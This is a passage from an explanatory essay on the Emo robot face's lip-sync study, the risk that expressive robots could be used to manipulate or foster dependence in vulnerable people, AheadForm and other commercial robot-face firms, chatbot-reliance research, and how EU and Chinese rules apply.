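Hu and colleagues recruited 1,300 people online, and each judged one of 13 short clips. Viewers saw a synthesized video above three recordings of the physical robot, one each for the lab's method, the loudness method and the landmark method. They chose the recording that best matched the synthesized video in lip motion and timing. The lab's method was chosen by 812 viewers, or 62.5 percent, compared with about 33 percent expected by chance. It received the most votes on every clip, between 54 and 72 percent. Among men, 72 percent chose it, compared with 55 percent of women.

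Of the other two methods, viewers preferred the loudness method, which got 23 percent of the votes to 14 percent for landmarks, even though it had the worst error scores of all. So a closer match by the lab's measure did not always look better to people, which is a reason to be cautious about judging any robot face by geometry alone.

The survey supports the team's modest conclusion. They write that they wanted to know whether their method improved on simpler ones, not whether it had reached a certain level of realism. A viewer could pick the best of three recordings and still find it unconvincing. The reference video also showed viewers what to look for, so the survey does not show which robot they would have preferred without it.

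The survey is even weaker evidence about trust. Someone may prefer the way one version of a robot moves its lips without being any more willing to take its advice. The viewers watched a few seconds of looped speech from a robot that could not respond to them, then answered a question about its lips. Hofree and colleagues' experiments also suggest that people react differently to a robot on a screen than to one in the room. A test of trust would put people in front of the talking face and give them a decision to make, as the Pepper study did, then count how often they took the robot's advice when it was good and when it was bad.

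## Could a robot that smiles on cue manipulate people?

Manipulating people means steering their feelings or choices in a way that bypasses their judgment. A well-timed smile could help, because people tend to return smiles without deciding to. Lipson himself has raised the danger, but he and his colleagues didn't explain what it was until almost two years later.

### Lipson's warnings

When the university announced Emo in March 2024, Lipson told Evarts that it is "incumbent upon developers and users to exercise prudence and ethical considerations." He named no particular danger. He expected robots that read and mimic expressions to offer "companionship, assistance, and even empathy," and he imagined talking to one as comfortably as to a friend. Prudence is hard for users, though, because a person facing Emo can't see what triggers its smile or whose purposes the smile serves.

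In November 2024 Lipson told the journalist Emily Chang that "AI will kill us with love," in the first episode of *Posthuman*, a Bloomberg documentary series. Columbia Engineering's *Roboticist Hod Lipson Featured in New Bloomberg Docuseries* (2024) quotes the line without context. Recall's automatic summary of the episode, *What Happens When Robots Don’t Need Us Anymore?* (2024), omits it, but the part about Emo includes a prediction that people will form relationships with robots and connect with them quickly, especially through facial communication. Lipson was therefore probably talking about attachment, not violent machines. Robert Mahari, a researcher at MIT and Harvard, raises a similar concern in MIT Media Lab's *Will we love A.I too much?*, where he dismisses the fear of an AI takeover and argues that people may like AI too much to stop using it.

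By January 2026 the warnings were more concrete, though Lipson himself told Columbia Engineering only that "we have to go slowly and carefully" with a powerful technology. In the lip-motion paper he coauthored, Hu and colleagues write that someone could exploit a robot's emotional connection with people to gain the trust of unsuspecting users, and that even well-meant robots could create attachments that damage normal relationships. They tell designers to guard against emotional manipulation and overtrust, or relying on a machine more than its abilities or its makers' interests justify. They consider these risks especially acute for children, older adults and people with cognitive decline.

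Just before this warning, they recommend such robots for education and for slowing cognitive decline in elder care. So the people they consider most vulnerable are also among the intended users, and they don't explain how designers should protect these people. The paper credits Hu with leading the writing, so the lab's most detailed warning comes largely from someone who had already founded a company to build robot faces.

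Lipson has since talked mostly about other topics. In Lab to Market Leadership's *Why Great Labs Need Breadth*, a podcast interview from spring 2026, he predicted that engineers would solve physical intelligence in the early 2030s and said he couldn't wait. He also warned that, for people who wait for instructions, "the machines will decide for you," but he was urging students to be confident, not discussing emotional influence. In November he was the first guest on Columbia's *Moonshot* podcast. Columbia Engineering's episode description (2026) mentions creativity, design and the difficulty of physical AI, but not emotional influence.

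### How a smile could become influence

A simultaneous smile suggests a shared feeling. The worry is that Emo gives this signal even though, on the usual view, a machine like this feels nothing. Ameca, another expressive robot in the Bloomberg episode, is similar. According to Recall, it uses a language model and an analysis of meaning to choose which animations to display.

People respond to these signals anyway, as the students who smiled back at the Einstein android did. More broadly, people subconsciously treat robots like living things even though they know robots are machines, according to Kate Darling, an MIT researcher who studies people's bonds with robots. She said this in the Lex Fridman Podcast episode *Kate Darling*, recorded shortly before the pandemic.

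Whoever decides when a robot smiles can influence the people who see it. Big Think's *Let’s have her mirror everything but anger and disgust*, a first-person account, describes programming a robot called Sophia to respond with a smile, an open mouth or wide eyes when its cameras picked up happiness, surprise or fear. The team left out anger and disgust because they wanted to lead people toward unconditional love and thought that mirroring those two emotions would trap people in their misery. They meant well, but they still chose what people should feel and used the robot's face to bring it about. A shop could use the same method to put its customers in the mood to buy.

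Human salespeople also smile on purpose, but a company with many robots could measure what works. Suppose its robots offer an upgrade to 100,000 people. Half of them meet a robot that copies their smiles late, and the other half meet one that smiles when they do. If 5 percent of the first group and 5.5 percent of the second buy the upgrade, the better-timed smile brings in 2,750 sales instead of 2,500. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of about 70, so the company could be fairly sure that the timing worked, though no single customer could tell whether it had influenced them. The cameras in the robot's eyes could also record how each person reacted.

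Such an experiment would need far more robots with expressive faces than exist today. Rachman, Lemon and Brady (2026), in *What “Safe Robot” Means*, estimate that manufacturers shipped about 2,500 humanoids in 2024 and cite a projection of around 82,000 for 2026, but most humanoids don't have expressive faces. No one has proven that smiles can change decisions in this way, either.

### Is the smile deceptive?

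Some philosophers object to robot companionship even when nobody profits from it. Robert and Linda Sparrow argued in their 2006 paper on the care of older people, *In the Hands of Machines?*, that it is unethical to try to replace real social contact with a robot's imitation of it. Robert Sparrow had previously written that people can benefit much from a robot pet only by deluding themselves about what it is. The Sparrows also predicted that care homes under pressure to save money would replace staff with robots, leaving residents with less human company.

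In *Alone Together* (2011), Sherry Turkle, who studies people's relationships with technology at MIT, describes a woman in a nursing home who stroked and comforted a robot seal called Paro. The woman was unhappy after a break with her son and believed that Paro was sad too. Turkle objects that Paro understood nothing, even if the woman felt better. She also worries that people who get used to this kind of company will expect less from one another.

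Users may be open to manipulation even when they know that Emo is a machine. Its blue skin makes clear that it isn't human, and one of the sentences in the lip-motion tests had the robot say that it was not designed to feel or be conscious. But if Darling is right that people treat robots as living things while knowing better, this knowledge doesn't stop them from responding. It offers even less protection to a small child or a person with dementia, who may not understand or remember what the robot is.

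Another reply is that people have always bonded with things that are not human. Darling compares robots to animals, which people have mostly treated as tools while making companions of a few. She said on the Lex Fridman Podcast that people have room in their lives for family, friends, pets and robots, each of which can provide a different kind of value. However, a company can keep controlling a robot after selling it, which is not true of a teddy bear. The description of *Are We Ready For AI To Get a Face...and a Body?*, a later Life With Machines interview with Darling, includes the question of whether a robot pet on a subscription plan belongs to its owner or to the corporation. If the company can switch the pet off when the payments stop, it can charge the owner to keep a pet they are attached to.

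The case for robot company is stronger when people are lonely or ill. Darling points out that people worry about robots replacing humans but rarely discuss robots "filling a hole where there's nothing." Hu has a similar hope for lonely people. They may well be right if the alternative is an empty room, but a robot's smile would be a poor substitute for a nurse who stops to chat. Rachman and colleagues imagine a care home in 2036 where humanoids carry the laundry and fetch water so that the staff have time to talk to residents. Emo's abilities suit the opposite arrangement, in which the robot keeps residents company.

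Telling people that a robot's smile is mechanical would not settle whether it manipulates them, since the smile could still lead them to buy more.

### What chatbot users' reliance suggests

The nearest evidence on emotional reliance comes from chatbots without faces. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (2025), by Fang, Liu and colleagues at the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, describes a four-week experiment with 981 people. The researchers randomly assigned participants to use a chatbot by text, with a neutral voice or with a more engaging voice. They also varied whether people discussed personal topics, impersonal topics or anything they liked. They measured loneliness, socializing with other people, emotional dependence on the chatbot and problematic use.

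People who used the chatbot more each day tended to be lonelier, more dependent on it, and less social, whichever version they had. But the researchers did not control how much people used it, so loneliness may have led to heavier use instead of the other way around. Everyone in the study used a chatbot, so the study also can't show whether they would have been better off without one. Participants who trusted the chatbot more tended to become more dependent on it, which matters for Emo because its builders hope its smile will create trust.

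The comparison between text and voice is more reliable because the researchers assigned participants to each at random. At first, the voices seemed to reduce loneliness and dependence compared with text. This advantage shrank among heavy users, especially those with the neutral voice. The engaging voice didn't have the worst results, which suggests that making a machine more humanlike doesn't always make people more dependent.

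A physical face could make people rely more on a machine. Darling says that a lot of research shows people respond more viscerally to something in their physical space than on a screen, and the android experiments found stronger mimicry in person. A face can also react while someone is still speaking, which might make the person feel heard. But a robot head stays in one place, unlike a phone, so if dependence comes from time spent with a machine, a robot might do less harm than a chatbot.

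### Expressive faces for sale

Hu is the founder of AheadForm, a start-up that makes lifelike robot faces. 周 (2026), in *一款靠脸吃饭的机器人，让雷军连投两轮*, traces the company's technology back to Emo and reports that it had raised seven rounds of funding by July 2026, two years after it was founded. The latest round was worth several hundred million yuan. Its main products are still heads and upper bodies, and 周 suggests that robots would need such a face for companionship, education, tourism and the home. The headline of Spooky (2026), *This $150,000 Eerily Realistic Humanoid Robot Head Is Making People Uncomfortable*, gives the price of one AheadForm head. At that price, the buyers are more likely to be institutions than lonely individuals.

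AheadForm's robots look much more human than the blue head from the lab. The video that made the company famous shows a robot, also called Emo, that has fine skin and looks like a girl. In 2024 Hu wanted people to think of Emo as a new species. But in July 2026 the interviewer in 第一财经's *对话首形科技U航* (2026) wrote that when the Origin F1 sits looking at you, you forget it is made of motors and code. If customers react the same way, it becomes harder to argue that they know they are dealing with a machine.

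In that interview Hu also describes Character Mind, software that connects a language model to the robot and gives it memories and a consistent personality. The headline quotes him as saying that people will come to like AI and that this can't be stopped. He may be right, but companies still decide how to use that affection. A company could use a robot's memory of a customer's bad week to comfort them better or to time a sales pitch.

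One of AheadForm's competitors is Lingyan, a Hangzhou start-up that was about two months old when 童 (2026) described it in *做过关节模组和灵巧手的00后 想给机器人造一张你不会害怕的人脸*. Its founder says its system can judge from the situation whether to smile with closed lips, grin or laugh heartily. The robot also looks away from strangers, since people don't like being stared at. Emo only has to predict the other person's expression, while Lingyan's system is meant to choose its own.

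Vătu (2026) reports in *Humanoid robots are getting even creepier (this one can cry on command)* that another robot can cry during an emotional conversation. Tears could put more pressure on a person than a smile does, because people feel they should comfort someone who is crying, although the woman with the robot seal offered comfort without seeing tears.

### What the law covers

Since February 2025, the European Union's AI Act has banned AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behavior. The ban applies only if the technique appreciably impairs a person's ability to make an informed decision and causes, or is reasonably likely to cause, significant harm. A related ban covers systems that exploit vulnerabilities due to age, disability, or social or economic circumstances, which could protect the groups that Hu and colleagues worry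 about. Because the harm must be significant, these bans would probably not cover a robot that charms someone into buying an unnecessary upgrade, but they probably would cover one that helps to talk a confused pensioner out of their savings.

The Act treats emotion recognition separately. It defines an emotion recognition system as one that identifies or infers people's emotions or intentions from biometric data, such as images of their faces. Detecting an obvious expression, such as a smile or a frown, does not count unless the system uses it to infer an emotion, such as happiness.

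The EU's AI Act bans AI that infers emotions in workplaces and schools, except for medical or safety reasons. In most other settings, companies may use it but have to tell the people exposed to it. The Act also classes emotion recognition as high-risk, but the extra duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet.

Emo is a borderline case. Its conversant model uses only facial landmarks, which suggests that it detects expressions rather than inferring emotions. But its builders have said that coexpression requires correctly inferring a person's emotional state. Evarts also writes that Emo observes tiny changes in people's faces "as they begin to form an intent to smile," and the legal definition covers intentions as well as emotions. A company selling a robot like Emo to European schools would have good reason to avoid claiming that it infers either. The Act exempts systems developed solely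 for scientific research, so the definition matters more for products than for the lab's own robot.

These rules also cover only what a machine infers from a person's face, not the expressions the machine makes. A robot that cried at a scripted moment, without analyzing anyone, would not be an emotion recognition system. The Act requires providers to make sure people know they are interacting with AI unless this is obvious, but a robot could meet that requirement and still cry to manipulate them. The ban on manipulation would then be the Act's main protection.

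China's internet regulator has dealt with attachment more directly. In December 2025 it published draft rules for AI services that simulate a human personality and engage people emotionally. The draft is not binding, and the final rules may differ. Under the draft, providers could not design a service to replace social contact, control users' psychology or make them dependent. They would have to remind people that they are talking to a machine, prompt them to take a break after two continuous hours, and get a guardian's consent before offering emotional companionship to a minor. A talking robot with a memory and a consistent personality seems to fit the draft's description, even if it never infers emotions from faces.
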